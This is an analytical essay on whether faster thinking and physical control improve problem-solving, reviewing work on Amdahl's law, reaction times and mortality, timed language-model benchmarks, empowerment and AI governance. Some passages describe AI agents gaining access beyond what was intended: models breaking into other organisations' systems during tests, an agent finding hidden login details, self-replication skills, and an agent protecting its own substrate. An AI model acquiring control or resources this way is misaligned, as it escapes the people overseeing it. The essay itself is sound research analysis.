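Even a very fast thinker has to wait for other things, such as deliveries, experiments and signatures. Computer engineers have a formula for this, usually known as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same, the project as a whole speeds up by

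1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A project might take 100 days, with 80 spent thinking and 20 waiting. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the total to 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8 times. Unlimited speed would still leave the 20 days of waiting, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 times. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person therefore does almost no better than one that thinks 100 times faster. Halving the waiting would help more. With 10 days of waiting and thinking only ten times faster, the project would take 18 days, less than with unlimited thinking speed and the original delays.

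Software is a good place to look for this effect, because AI systems write code quickly and the work needs few physical materials. A striking example from 2026 is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 34 lines a minute around the clock. A port is a nearly ideal task for a fast machine because it converts an existing program to a new language or platform, so most questions about what the new version should do are already settled. There is little reason to expect the same pace when people still have to agree on what they want. The number of lines is also a poor measure of a program's value.

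A study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes that a programmer submits for others to review. If this reflects faster work on each change, the formula implies that the part AI accelerated originally took at least 52 per cent of the time, even if AI made that part instantaneous (1 − 1/2.09 ≈ 0.52). But developers can also reach 2.09 by running several AI agents at once or by splitting their changes into smaller pieces, which raises throughput without necessarily finishing any single change sooner.

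Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that coding activity rose by as much as 180 per cent, while releases of finished products rose by 30 per cent. If we treat these as speed-ups of 2.8 and 1.3, the formula implies that coding took about 36 per cent of the time needed for a release. Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent. The calculation is rough because 180 per cent is the top of a range, activity isn't the same as speed, and teams choose when to release. But we would expect this gap if people still review, test and decide at human speed.

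The ceiling in the formula depends on the project keeping its original structure. A fast thinker may find ways to change that structure, for instance by simulating an experiment or by starting five other projects while it waits for a reply. Faster work can also lengthen the wait, for example if a reviewer who used to receive ten changes a week now receives thirty. When the delay comes from needing someone's approval or from a laboratory having only one machine, thinking faster may help to find a way round it, but often the team still needs the approval or a second machine.

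## Does faster processing help an organism or a machine survive?

A team that has to wait three weeks for an approval gains little from thinking faster. If speed matters anywhere, it should matter for survival, because a predator attacks whether or not its prey has decided what to do. People with quick reactions do live longer on average, but very few of them avoid death by dodging a danger, so their reaction speed may not explain the difference.

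### Reaction times and death rates

People with lower IQ scores tend to die earlier. In *Reaction time explains IQ's association with death*, Deary and Der (2005) suggested that less efficient processing might be part of the reason. In their sample from the west of Scotland, the effect of IQ on mortality was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for reaction time.

Few of the participants had died by then. Der and Deary (2018), in *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality*, followed up the same group after 29 years. They had full data on 1,350 people, who were about 56 at the start, and 833 of them had died. People who were one standard deviation slower on the four-choice reaction test died at a rate 30 per cent higher, a hazard ratio of 1.30. The ratio fell to 1.24 after adjustment for sex, smoking and social class. The reasoning test gave almost the same ratios,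 1.29 before this adjustment and 1.23 after it.

Der and Deary then put the reasoning score and a combined reaction-time score into one model. The hazard ratio for reasoning fell from 1.23 to 1.13, and the ratio for reaction time was 1.19. Both were significant. On the model's logarithmic scale, reaction time accounted for about two fifths of the link between reasoning and death, so the title of the 2005 paper claimed too much.

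Other samples show a similar pattern. *Reaction Time and Mortality from the Major Causes of Death* (Hagger-Johnson, Deary and colleagues, 2014) used NHANES III, a US national health survey in which 5,134 adults aged 20 to 59 took a simple reaction test of 50 trials. Over about 15 years, 378 of them died. Adjusted for age, sex and ethnic minority status, the hazard ratio was 1.25 for each standard deviation (58 milliseconds) of slower reaction time. *Pre-pandemic cognitive function and COVID-19 mortality* (Batty, Deary and Gale, 2021) found a ratio of 1.15 among half a million British volunteers aged 40 to 69, of whom 31,187 had died. Its reaction-time score averaged only four button presses, and this noise probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

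Deary is an author of all these studies, so confirmation from other groups would be useful. *Is intraindividual reaction time variability an independent cognitive predictor of mortality?* used a different cohort of 861 older people in Sydney. Reaction times averaged 779 milliseconds among the 191 who died within eight years and 743 among the survivors. But those who died were also three and a half years older on average, so this raw comparison is weak evidence.

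A link can also be real without helping much with prediction. *A Novel Score for mHealth Apps to Predict and Prevent Mortality* tested a health risk score on 1,440 people from the same US survey. The score ranked a person who died as higher risk than one who survived about 68 per cent of the time, whether or not it included reaction time.

### Accidents, health and education

Quick reactions might save lives by preventing accidents, and some evidence suggests that training processing speed makes driving safer. *Are interventions effective at improving driving in older drivers?* describes a trial in four US states that gave older people ten training sessions. Those who trained their processing speed had fewer at-fault crashes per year of driving, as did those who trained their reasoning, but memory training made no significant difference. In *A Portable Platform for Evaluation of Visual Performance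 in Glaucoma Patients*, drivers who had crashed in the previous three years were much slower on a visual processing test, though only 10 of the 114 drivers had crashed.

However, accidents are too rare to explain the mortality figures. Only 10 of the 833 deaths in the Scottish group had external causes, the category that includes accidents. Even if each standard deviation of slowness had doubled the rate of these deaths, total deaths would have risen by only about 1 per cent. Accidents cause a larger share of deaths among young adults, so they may matter more at that age.

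Deary and Der suggested that reaction time may indicate how well the whole body is working. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes their phrase for this, "the organism's integrity". Infections are a good way to test the idea, because reacting quickly doesn't help anyone avoid a virus. Batty and colleagues found that people whose reactions had been one standard deviation slower, on tests at least ten years earlier, died of COVID-19 at an 18 per cent higher rate. Gale, Deary and Batty (2019), in *Cognitive ability and risk of death from lower respiratory tract infection*, had reported a similar link between cognitive ability and deaths from pneumonia and influenza.

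Two details suggest that slow reactions are a warning sign and that speed itself doesn't protect people. Among the British volunteers, only the slowest third had a higher risk of dying from COVID-19 than the fastest third. In the US survey, how much a person's reaction times varied predicted death better than their average did, and the average was no longer a significant predictor once Hagger-Johnson and colleagues adjusted for this variation. Speeding up a brain wouldn't necessarily make its reaction times more consistent.

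Some participants may already have been ill when they took the test. When Hagger-Johnson and colleagues left out deaths in the first five years, the hazard ratio fell from 1.25 to 1.14. They treat this as reassuring because the overall pattern remained, but the exclusion removed about 40 per cent of the association on the logarithmic scale. The Scottish results also pose a problem for the idea of general bodily integrity. We would expect a measure of overall health to predict both stroke and cancers unrelated to smoking, but reaction time had no clear link with either. Another British survey, which used the same equipment, did find a link with stroke, so the Scottish result may be peculiar to that sample.

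Education and income could also explain the association, if people with more of both react faster and live longer for other reasons. In the US survey, adjusting for education removed 31 per cent of the association, and adjusting for occupation and income removed 29 per cent. These two reductions overlap, since adjusting for all the measured factors together, including smoking, diet and blood pressure, removed only 37 per cent and left a hazard ratio of 1.15. In the Scottish group, adjusting for sex, smoking and social class removed about 18 per cent of the association for the four-choice test.

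People with more education seem to live longer. *Cardiovascular risk factors and lifestyle behaviours in relation to longevity* used genetic variants that predict education as a natural experiment, because people receive their genes before their circumstances can affect them. Each standard deviation of genetically predicted education raised the odds of living past the 90th percentile of lifespan by 64 per cent. But many of these variants also affect mental ability, so the result doesn't separate the effect of schooling from that of mental ability.

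Health and social circumstances together explain the pattern better than accidents do. None of the cohort studies increased anyone's processing speed, so we can't infer from them that speeding up a mind without changing anything else would help it last longer.

### When speed acts directly

In *Do faster starts increase the probability of evading predators?*, Walker and colleagues (2005) exposed guppies to attacks by pike cichlids, a predatory fish. The guppies that started faster were more likely to escape. An attack lasts a fraction of a second, so a better escape plan would not help a guppy that took too long to form it.

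A fast start depends on muscles and body shape as well as nerves, and it is close to a reflex. The experiment therefore supports the claim that responding sooner helps a guppy survive an attack, but it doesn't show that thinking faster would.

Evidence from vision bears more directly on processing speed. An animal sees a flashing light as steady if it flashes quickly enough, and the rate at which this happens measures how finely the animal's visual system divides time. Healy and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, compared this rate across 34 vertebrate species and found that smaller animals and those with higher metabolic rates for their size tended to see faster flicker. This might matter when a predator attacks. A predator lunging at two metres per second moves about 3 centimetres between glimpses if its prey's eye takes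 60 a second, but about 13 centimetres if the eye takes 15. Small animals can also turn quickly enough to use the extra information. The study did not measure survival, so the benefit is an inference.

If fast vision is so useful, why don't all animals have it? One reason is energy. A nerve cell's membrane behaves like a leaky electrical store, and its response time is roughly

response time = resistance × capacitance

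A cell with the same capacitance needs half the resistance to respond in half the time, so it must keep about twice as many channels open. Roughly twice as many ions then leak through, and the cell has to use energy to pump them back, even when nothing is happening. Faster vision also leaves less light for each glimpse. An eye that takes twice as many glimpses per second collects half as much light in each, so its picture gets noisier in the dark. For a large animal that lives in deep water and has few predators, the drawbacks of fast vision could easily outweigh the benefits.

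### What mass extinctions reward

A guppy can survive an attack even if its species later dies out. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) uses this difference between individual and species survival to challenge the value of general intelligence. Klotz accepts that intelligence has made humans dominant, but argues that humans' 300,000-year history is too short to show that it works as a long-term strategy. By comparison, horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence.

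Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. About 76 per cent of species died out after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Species with small bodies, varied diets and burrowing or aquatic habits were more likely to survive, and palaeontologists do not list brain size as a factor. The surviving mammals were small insect-eaters with modest brains. Mammal brains grew larger afterwards, as mammals spread into the places dinosaurs had occupied. Klotz also cites a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that larger-brained mammals were at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Yet birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild. A large brain may therefore help an individual bird or mammal survive while making its species slower to recover from a disaster.

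The age of horseshoe crabs, a group of species, should be compared with that of mammals or primates rather than that of *Homo sapiens*, a single species. Choosing the longest-lived groups also leaves out the many species that lacked general intelligence and died out. A factor can be missing from a list of those that helped species survive extinctions because nobody tested it. Klotz acknowledges that no species in any past extinction was intelligent enough to foresee an asteroid and deflect it. Past extinctions therefore don't show how such a species would do.

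The argument also has little to do with speed. Relative brain size is a rough proxy for intelligence and an even rougher one for how fast a brain works, and large brains are often in large animals, which tend to have slower vision. If Healy and colleagues' pattern held 66 million years ago, the small survivors may well have had faster vision than many of the animals that died. That wouldn't show that fast vision saved them, because small animals also need less food, which probably matters more than quick reactions in a dark, cold year after an impact.

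Klotz treats speed as a danger. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz argues that intelligence tends to produce the means of its own destruction, and that artificial intelligence might do so much sooner. One technological species is weak evidence for a general law, but the worry about speed is reasonable. If a system acts much faster than people can respond, some of its mistakes may become irreversible before anyone can notice and correct them.

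### Language models against the clock

Researchers can deliberately change a machine's speed. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 language models in a fighting game and in simulated share trading. The models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models usually decide better but take longer. Storing the parameters with fewer bits makes a model faster but somewhat reduces its quality.

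In *Street Fighter*, a model with 3 billion parameters and a response time of 195 milliseconds came first. One with 7 billion parameters and a response time of 354 milliseconds came second. The weaker model clearly won by being faster. But the fastest of the top six, with 1.5 billion parameters and a response time of 142 milliseconds, came sixth. It made poor choices, and its extra speed did not help because the game can process only about five actions a second.

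In simulated trading, by contrast, a larger, slower model did better than a smaller, faster one. The simulation used second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from a single day in August 2024, and gave better prices to models that answered sooner. The 14-billion-parameter model took 713 milliseconds to respond and earned 26.5 per cent in a day. The 7-billion-parameter model responded in about half the time and lost 7.3 per cent. A slower version of the smaller model lost only 3.3 per cent, and Kang and colleagues suggest that quick responses can increase the rate of loss when the decisions are bad.

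They also compressed the 3-billion-parameter model step by step and had each compressed version fight the original. The compressed model won 72.5 per cent of matches with a response time of 222 milliseconds, 80 per cent at 200 and 12.5 per cent at 178, by which point compression had badly damaged its judgment. Each pair played 40 matches, so the difference between 72.5 and 80 per cent is three wins and could easily be luck, but the drop to five wins is too large to be luck. Small models also got worked examples tailored to the game's characters, so the results don't show the effect of speed alone.

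Newer models face the same trade-off in less game-like work. In *StreamDecisionBench*, Lin and Wang (2026) used simulated streams of events from software debugging, an assembly line, a customer support call and a voice-controlled presentation. In one stream, a system has to pause a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. Each decision stays in force until the next one arrives, so an answer that was right when the system was asked can be out of date by the time it takes effect. Lin and Wang measured the share of time that the decision in force was correct.

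For a system whose answers are always right, that share is roughly

1 − (number of periods × delay) / total time

where a new period begins whenever the correct decision changes. A typical stream has about 23 periods. With an update every 8 seconds, it lasts 480 seconds. GPT-6 Astra, on its lowest reasoning setting, takes about 2.35 seconds to answer, so its decisions should be up to date about 89 per cent of the time. Almost all its answers were right, and its measured score was 87.5 per cent. Jev, a commercial model built for fast decisions, takes 0.23 seconds. Its decisions should be up to date 99 per cent of the time, but only 62 per cent of its answers were right, and it scored 61.6.

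When updates come every half-second, the same stream lasts 30 seconds and a period lasts about 1.3 seconds on average, so most of Astra's answers arrive after the correct decision has changed. According to the formula, the two models should perform about equally when updates come every two to two and a half seconds, but the formula is less accurate at those intervals because some periods are shorter than Astra's delay.

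Lin and Wang's main score averages over intervals from half a second to 8 seconds, giving equal weight to each doubling:

| Model and setting | Median response time | Correct when untimed | Timed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | about 1.4 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
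| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | about 1.3 s | 43.5% | 30.9% |

The timed ranking is very different from the untimed one. Jev came first of these six settings with the second-worst judgment, and Astra came fourth with near-perfect judgment. But if the range of intervals starts at one second instead of half a second, Astra ranks ahead of Jev.

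Terra and Luna give the most informative comparison because each was tested with and without reasoning. Both answered about a second sooner without it. Terra kept most of its accuracy and its timed score rose by about 3 points, while Luna lost more than half of its accuracy and its timed score fell by about 15 points. Saving a second can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on how well the model decides without reasoning.

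An operator may be able to use a fast model and a slower one together. The best result, 69.5 per cent, came from pairing Perplexity's fast decision model with Astra, which corrected the fast model's answers a couple of seconds later. Lin and Wang calculated this from separate recordings of the two models, so the pair might work less well when run together. The rule for combining answers also matters. When Lin and Wang paired Jev with Terra at one-second intervals and let Terra's late answers replace newer ones from Jev, the pair did worse than Jev alone.

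Lin and Wang wrote all the scenarios themselves and fixed every event in advance, so a wrong decision had no effect on what happened next. In a real support call, the customer might hang up after one. Lin and Wang also cite three other 2026 papers, including *Gaia2* by Froger and colleagues, on tests in which the timing of an action counts. They report that faster models can beat models that reason better on those tests too.

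### Why a timed game is a poor model of survival

Speed helped the guppy, the *Street Fighter* model and Jev because their surroundings changed before a slower response could take effect. How much speed helps depends on how long a response takes relative to how quickly events change. Cutting response time from 2 seconds to 0.2 seconds helps a lot when the right answer changes every second, but very little when it changes once an hour. The faster response also has to be good enough to act on, as the smaller trading model and Luna show.

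A player in these contests can start a new match after every defeat, so winning 80 per cent of matches is an excellent record. But a guppy that escapes 80 per cent of attacks has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten of them (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), assuming the attacks are independent. To have a 90 per cent chance, it needs to escape about 99 per cent of the time. A fast system that is usually right can earn a high average score, but survival can depend on avoiding a rare mistake, which may take more time or caution. The guppy can also improve its chances by avoiding attacks altogether, for example by staying out of the predator's pool.

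Survival has no obvious meaning for a language model. A model that loses a fight in *Street Fighter* is still on the disk, and its owner can run many copies of it. It stays in use as long as somebody pays for electricity and working chips, so even a model that wins every match can disappear if its owner stops paying. Answering faster gives it no control over the power supply.

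## What does control over hardware and the physical world add to problem-solving?

A language model would need some physical control to keep its own power supply running. Physical control covers both the system's own substrate (the chips, electricity and data centres it runs on, and the number of copies that run) and other matter, such as robots, laboratories and factories.

A piece of hardware belongs to the substrate if changing it changes how the system computes. New chips in a crate carried by a warehouse robot are still outside the substrate. They become part of it once a technician installs them and the system starts running on them.

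Using hardware is different from controlling it. A model may run on ten thousand chips and be unable to keep even one of them switched on, because the operator decides when they run. A simple scheduling program that couldn't solve a school maths problem may be able to start and stop all ten thousand.

### The machinery a system runs on

More memory lets a system tell more situations apart. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) shows that the number of possible internal states sets an upper limit on the capacity of any agent that is part of its environment. An agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, so it can't distinguish more than 1,024 different pasts, however good its design. An eleventh bit doubles the limit. When a system with billions of bits fails at a problem, though, the cause is usually something other than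 this limit.

Electricity, faster chips and extra copies of itself let a system do more work before a deadline. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI models' success rate on skills needed for self-replication rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

None of this makes the same program better at a problem within a fixed number of steps, but training can. A system that controlled enough chips could test changes to its own design or train a successor, which might solve problems that the original could not solve in any amount of time. This seems to be the most important way that controlling hardware could improve problem-solving, though the system would also need to know what to train.

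Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves out the hardware an agent runs on, because an unspecified machine outside the environment computes the agent's actions. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this outside machine in stages.

An agent designed to get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure would compute for ever and never act, because nothing limits its thinking. Orseau and Ring started from this practical defect. Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", from 1995, holds the computer fixed and gives the agent a short time for each turn, for example a hundredth of a second. If the agent has no action ready, it makes a default move. Orseau and Ring then put the agent's program and memory inside the environment, where other things can rewrite them. On each turn the agent proposes a new version of itself, and the environment returns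 the version that will exist. In the last stage, the environment also does the agent's computing, so it determines how much computation the agent gets and a separate time limit is no longer needed.

The value of a history h is then

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) · [γ · u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

The history is the sequence of states the agent has been in so far. The sum runs over every possible next state π, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces it. The function u scores the history, including the new state, between 0 and 1, and γ sets how much that moment counts. The formula has no separate term for the agent's action because the environment itself produces the agent's choices. The only free choice is the programmers' choice of the initial program, whose length is limited.

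Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and it scores 1 for every moment the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can drift in and destroy it. An agent that learned to avoid or deflect gliders would protect its own substrate, and deflecting one would mean acting on other matter. Orseau and Ring add that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may quickly blur once the two interact.

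In this framework, an agent can improve the device it runs on, so gaining control of that substrate is one of the things intelligence can achieve. An agent's score also depends heavily on its environment. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it zero and gives every other agent the maximum score. The framework offers a definition but no experiments, and nobody can use it to score a real system. But it makes a complete separation between intelligence and substrate hard to defend in principle. In practice, an operator can still remove a system's access to its own servers without changing how well it answers questions.

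### What a laboratory adds

Physical control helps with problem-solving mainly by supplying evidence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. More reasoning in 1965 would not have settled whether it existed. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, also gives an example from medicine. There may be about 10³³ drug-like molecules, and each takes days or weeks to make, weeks or months to test for toxicity, and years to put through clinical trials. A system with a laboratory can find out which of its guesses are wrong and make better ones.

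If a system loses access to a laboratory, it can still use the results of its experiments to solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Luuk would call this a gain in knowledge rather than intelligence, since he defines intelligence by how well a system chooses hypotheses when its knowledge stays fixed. He argues that Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have produced the theory of relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and about two thousand years of measurements.

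An automated laboratory could run many experiments at once. Luuk replies that this increases the number of experiments completed in a given time but often doesn't shorten the wait for any one result. A thousand laboratory benches can test a thousand compounds in a month, but finding out what a compound does to a patient over ten years still takes ten years. Running that many experiments also takes equipment and permission, so it requires more control to begin with.

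Control of other matter can also become control of the substrate, though more slowly. Some factories make chips, but they must first obtain machines and materials, and somebody must then install the chips.

### Counting the futures an agent can choose

A count of chips or robots is a poor measure of control, because it leaves out what the system can do with them. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* a measure that applies to any agent with sensors and some means of acting. An agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry into its future states, as its own sensors register them:

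empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action and S is the sensor reading that follows it. I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the sensor reading. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the idea, describes an agent in a maze that can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In an open space it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corridor, walls block two of its moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment drops to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

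Unreliable actions carry less information. A switch that always turns a lamp on or off as intended carries 1 bit. If it does the opposite one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, and if it has no effect on the lamp, it carries none.

Salge and colleagues motivate empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because it is good to have options. The same calculation works for longer plans. In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, an agent that plans five steps ahead has 3,125 sequences of moves, but many of them end in the same place. Its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cell, where it can reach about 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best one, where it can reach about 46. This version assumes that the agent chooses all five moves in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes a later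 extension by Philippe Capdepuy to agents that respond to feedback.

Empowerment has the advantage of separating control from problem-solving by definition, because it doesn't depend on how clever the agent is. The maximum assumes that the agent is free to choose any action, so a brilliant agent and a foolish one in the same place, with the same moves and sensors, have the same empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the connection between an agent and its environment, and proposes dividing it by the energy used.

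Empowerment is an incomplete measure of physical control, though, because it depends on what the agent can sense as well as what it can change. If the maze contains a box that the agent can push but can't see, the box adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. Giving the agent a sensor for the box raises its empowerment near the box, although it can change no more of the world than before.

The measure also counts outcomes without weighting them by importance, so a switch for a lamp and a switch for a city's electricity both give 1 bit. The result depends on how many steps ahead are considered, too. If the agent in the 10 by 10 maze gets 100 steps, it can reach every cell from any starting point, so every position has an empowerment of about 6.64 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes the corridor from the open space.

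### Empowerment in language models

Nobody can list all the states an agent might reach on the web, so *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents an algorithm that estimates empowerment from records of what an agent read and did. The algorithm converts each piece of text to a list of numbers, so that descriptions of the same situation end up close together. It then predicts a later state twice, first from the current situation alone and then from both the situation and the agent's action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the agent has. On small puzzles, where Song and colleagues could also calculate empowerment directly, the two methods ranked situations similarly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

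However, they changed the definition so that "effective empowerment" depends on the choices an agent actually makes rather than the best it could make. When they stopped the agents from reasoning step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a grid with movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The agents still had the same moves available, so the loss came from using them badly.

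Effective empowerment therefore combines control with problem-solving, so its rise with success is less surprising. Song and colleagues also calculated its theoretical maximum for the two puzzles and found that agents achieved a smaller share of that maximum as the puzzles got harder. It would be more informative to report the maximum and the share separately, because the maximum describes the situation and the share describes how well the agent uses it.

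On realistic tasks the results were mixed. Song and colleagues tested four models on copies of websites. They found a rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward of 0.83 to 0.94 on three kinds of site, but no clear relationship on a shopping site, where agents had to reason about prices. With all four kinds of site combined, the correlation was only 0.39. A Qwen model had high effective empowerment on a copy of Reddit while doing badly at its tasks, because in 40 per cent of its attempts it went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. In the retail part of a customer-service test, three Qwen models of different sizes passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the tasks. The smaller ones had higher effective empowerment because they issued invalid commands, which produced a wide variety of error messages.

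The most informative test involved a login page. An agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. It succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. (Mutual information can't really be negative, so the minus sign reflects error in the estimate.)

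Logging in let the agent do much more without making it any better at solving problems, which shows that control can change while ability stays fixed. But the agent needed some ability to log in. GPT-4o without any memory of its previous step failed to do so, as did the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Control and problem-solving are different concepts, but they can affect each other because a system can sometimes gain control by solving problems.

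### Is control worth more than intelligence?

Luuk argues that control matters more than intelligence for what a system can do in the world. He writes a system's real-world competence as

IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is usable knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. IKC stands for discoveries that need intelligence, KC for following known procedures, and C for the bare use of access or authority. An autocrat of ordinary ability, for example, can do enormous harm without understanding economics or public health.

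Luuk defines control as the set of actions that a system is both permitted and able to take. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, so permitted and actual access can differ. Luuk counts access gained by hacking as a later increase in control, so a list of permissions drawn up beforehand may understate what a system can do.

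Read as arithmetic, the sum can be rearranged:

IKC + KC + C = C(1 + K(1 + I))

Control (C) multiplies everything else, so a system without control scores zero. A system with full control but no knowledge scores 1, however intelligent it is. With full control and complete knowledge, it scores 2 if it has no intelligence and 3 if its intelligence is perfect. Intelligence can therefore raise the total by at most half.

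Luuk assumes that control dominates rather than showing it. He starts from four axioms, one of which is that a system unable to act or communicate has negligible impact, and chooses a simple expression that satisfies them, but other expressions would too. If the first term were 100 × IKC, the value for a system with full knowledge and control would rise from 2 to 102, instead of from 2 to 3, as its intelligence rose from 0 to 1.

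In his appendices, Luuk calls the sum an "accounting device" and says it is not a calibrated law. He multiplies I, K and C in the first term because that is the simplest way to make the term zero when knowledge or control is missing, and he accepts that other functions would do. It would therefore be unfair to hold him to the figure of one half. But his central hypothesis is that control ranks above knowledge and knowledge above intelligence. The formula adds no evidence for this ranking, which he supports with the axioms and the examples of Archimedes and the autocrats.

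The axiom about acting and communicating is also close to a tautology, since a system that can't affect anything has no effect. It shows that some control is necessary, but not that adding control helps more than adding intelligence. Runners need oxygen, for example, but most would gain little from having more of it in the air.

A further difficulty is that the formula describes a single moment. An intelligent system might persuade people to give it access, or find a password as GPT-4o did, and its high C would then partly result from its high I. Luuk addresses this separately, in a chain of conditions for a rapid catastrophe. He argues that separation of duties and hardware keys can stop one successful deception from turning into decisive control. That is plausible for a well-designed system, but it would take evidence to establish how many real systems are well designed.

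### A limit on the advantage of choosing well

Luuk also tries to calculate how much intelligence helps when every experiment takes the same time. Suppose an agent identifies the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that its next pick is productive is

β + (1 − β)r

If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and an agent with β = 0.1 does so with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The first agent therefore makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. If half the hypotheses are productive, it is only about 1.7 times as fast, because random picks also succeed often. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the advantage approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9. Luuk concludes that the ratio of the two intelligence levels caps the advantage,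 however difficult the task.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on β staying the same as the task gets harder. In this model the weaker agent spots the best hypothesis one time in ten, whether there are ten candidates or ten million, which real searchers are unlikely to manage. If the weaker agent had no insight and only one hypothesis in ten million were productive, an agent with β = 0.9 would be about nine million times faster. Luuk's formula rules this case out by requiring β to be above zero. Whether the advantage of intelligence has a useful ceiling therefore depends on how quickly weaker agents lose insight as problems get harder, which the formula doesn't include.

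### What the simulations measure

To test these ideas, Luuk simulated agents searching for discoveries. There were 100 possible discoveries, some of which the agent could test only after making others. In the harder scenarios, nine false leads accompanied each possible discovery. Each test took 1 unit of time in the digital domain and 100 units in the physical domain. Some versions added ten "chokepoints", tests that took longer because the agent had to wait for authorisation. The mean times to finish, over 100 runs, were:

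| Agent | Digital | Digital with chokepoints | Physical | Physical with chokepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 90.3 | 146 | 8,753 | 10,093 |
| β = 0.9 | 10.5 | 51.5 | 979 | 1,846 |
| β = 1 (perfect chooser) | 9.4 | 50.3 | 902 | 1,732 |

Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units in the physical domain, against 9.4 in the digital one. Nearly all of this difference comes from the number of units Luuk assigned to each test. At 100 units per physical test, the perfect chooser ran about nine tests, roughly as many as in the digital domain. The difference is therefore little evidence that the physical world slows down any intelligence.

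Luuk emphasises that chokepoints slow more intelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital domain, they made the agent with β = 0.9 take 4.9 times as long, but the agent with β = 0.1 only 1.6 times as long. The weaker agent still lost more time, 56 units against 41. The stronger agent's slowdown is larger as a ratio because it would have finished much sooner without chokepoints.

The table also contains evidence against the view that restricting an agent's control works better than limiting its intelligence. Reducing β from 0.9 to 0.1 delayed the agent more than the chokepoints did, raising its time from 10.5 to 90.3 units in the digital domain and from 979 to 8,753 in the physical one. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence causes substantial delays in every scenario, but argues that nobody could reduce a system's intelligence in time if it were improving itself very quickly, and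 that developers want capable systems anyway. Those arguments may be right, but they don't come from the simulation. The table can't show that limiting intelligence is better either, because longer authorisation delays would have reversed the comparison.

The simulation hardly represents problem-solving quality. All the agents made about the same number of discoveries, typically 9 to 12, and reached about the same final level. Intelligence affected only how soon they got there. The model does not allow for a system that could make a discovery the others would never make, however long they searched.

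A simulation can't establish that its own assumptions hold. Luuk says his simulation is not an empirical model of deployed AI systems, and he calls the fixed time per test its strongest structural assumption. He accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which the simulation leaves out. That omission matters because building better instruments is one of the main ways physical control could speed up discovery. To find out how much experiments hold AI systems back, researchers would have to give real systems access to real laboratories and measure how long the work takes.

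### What robots can do

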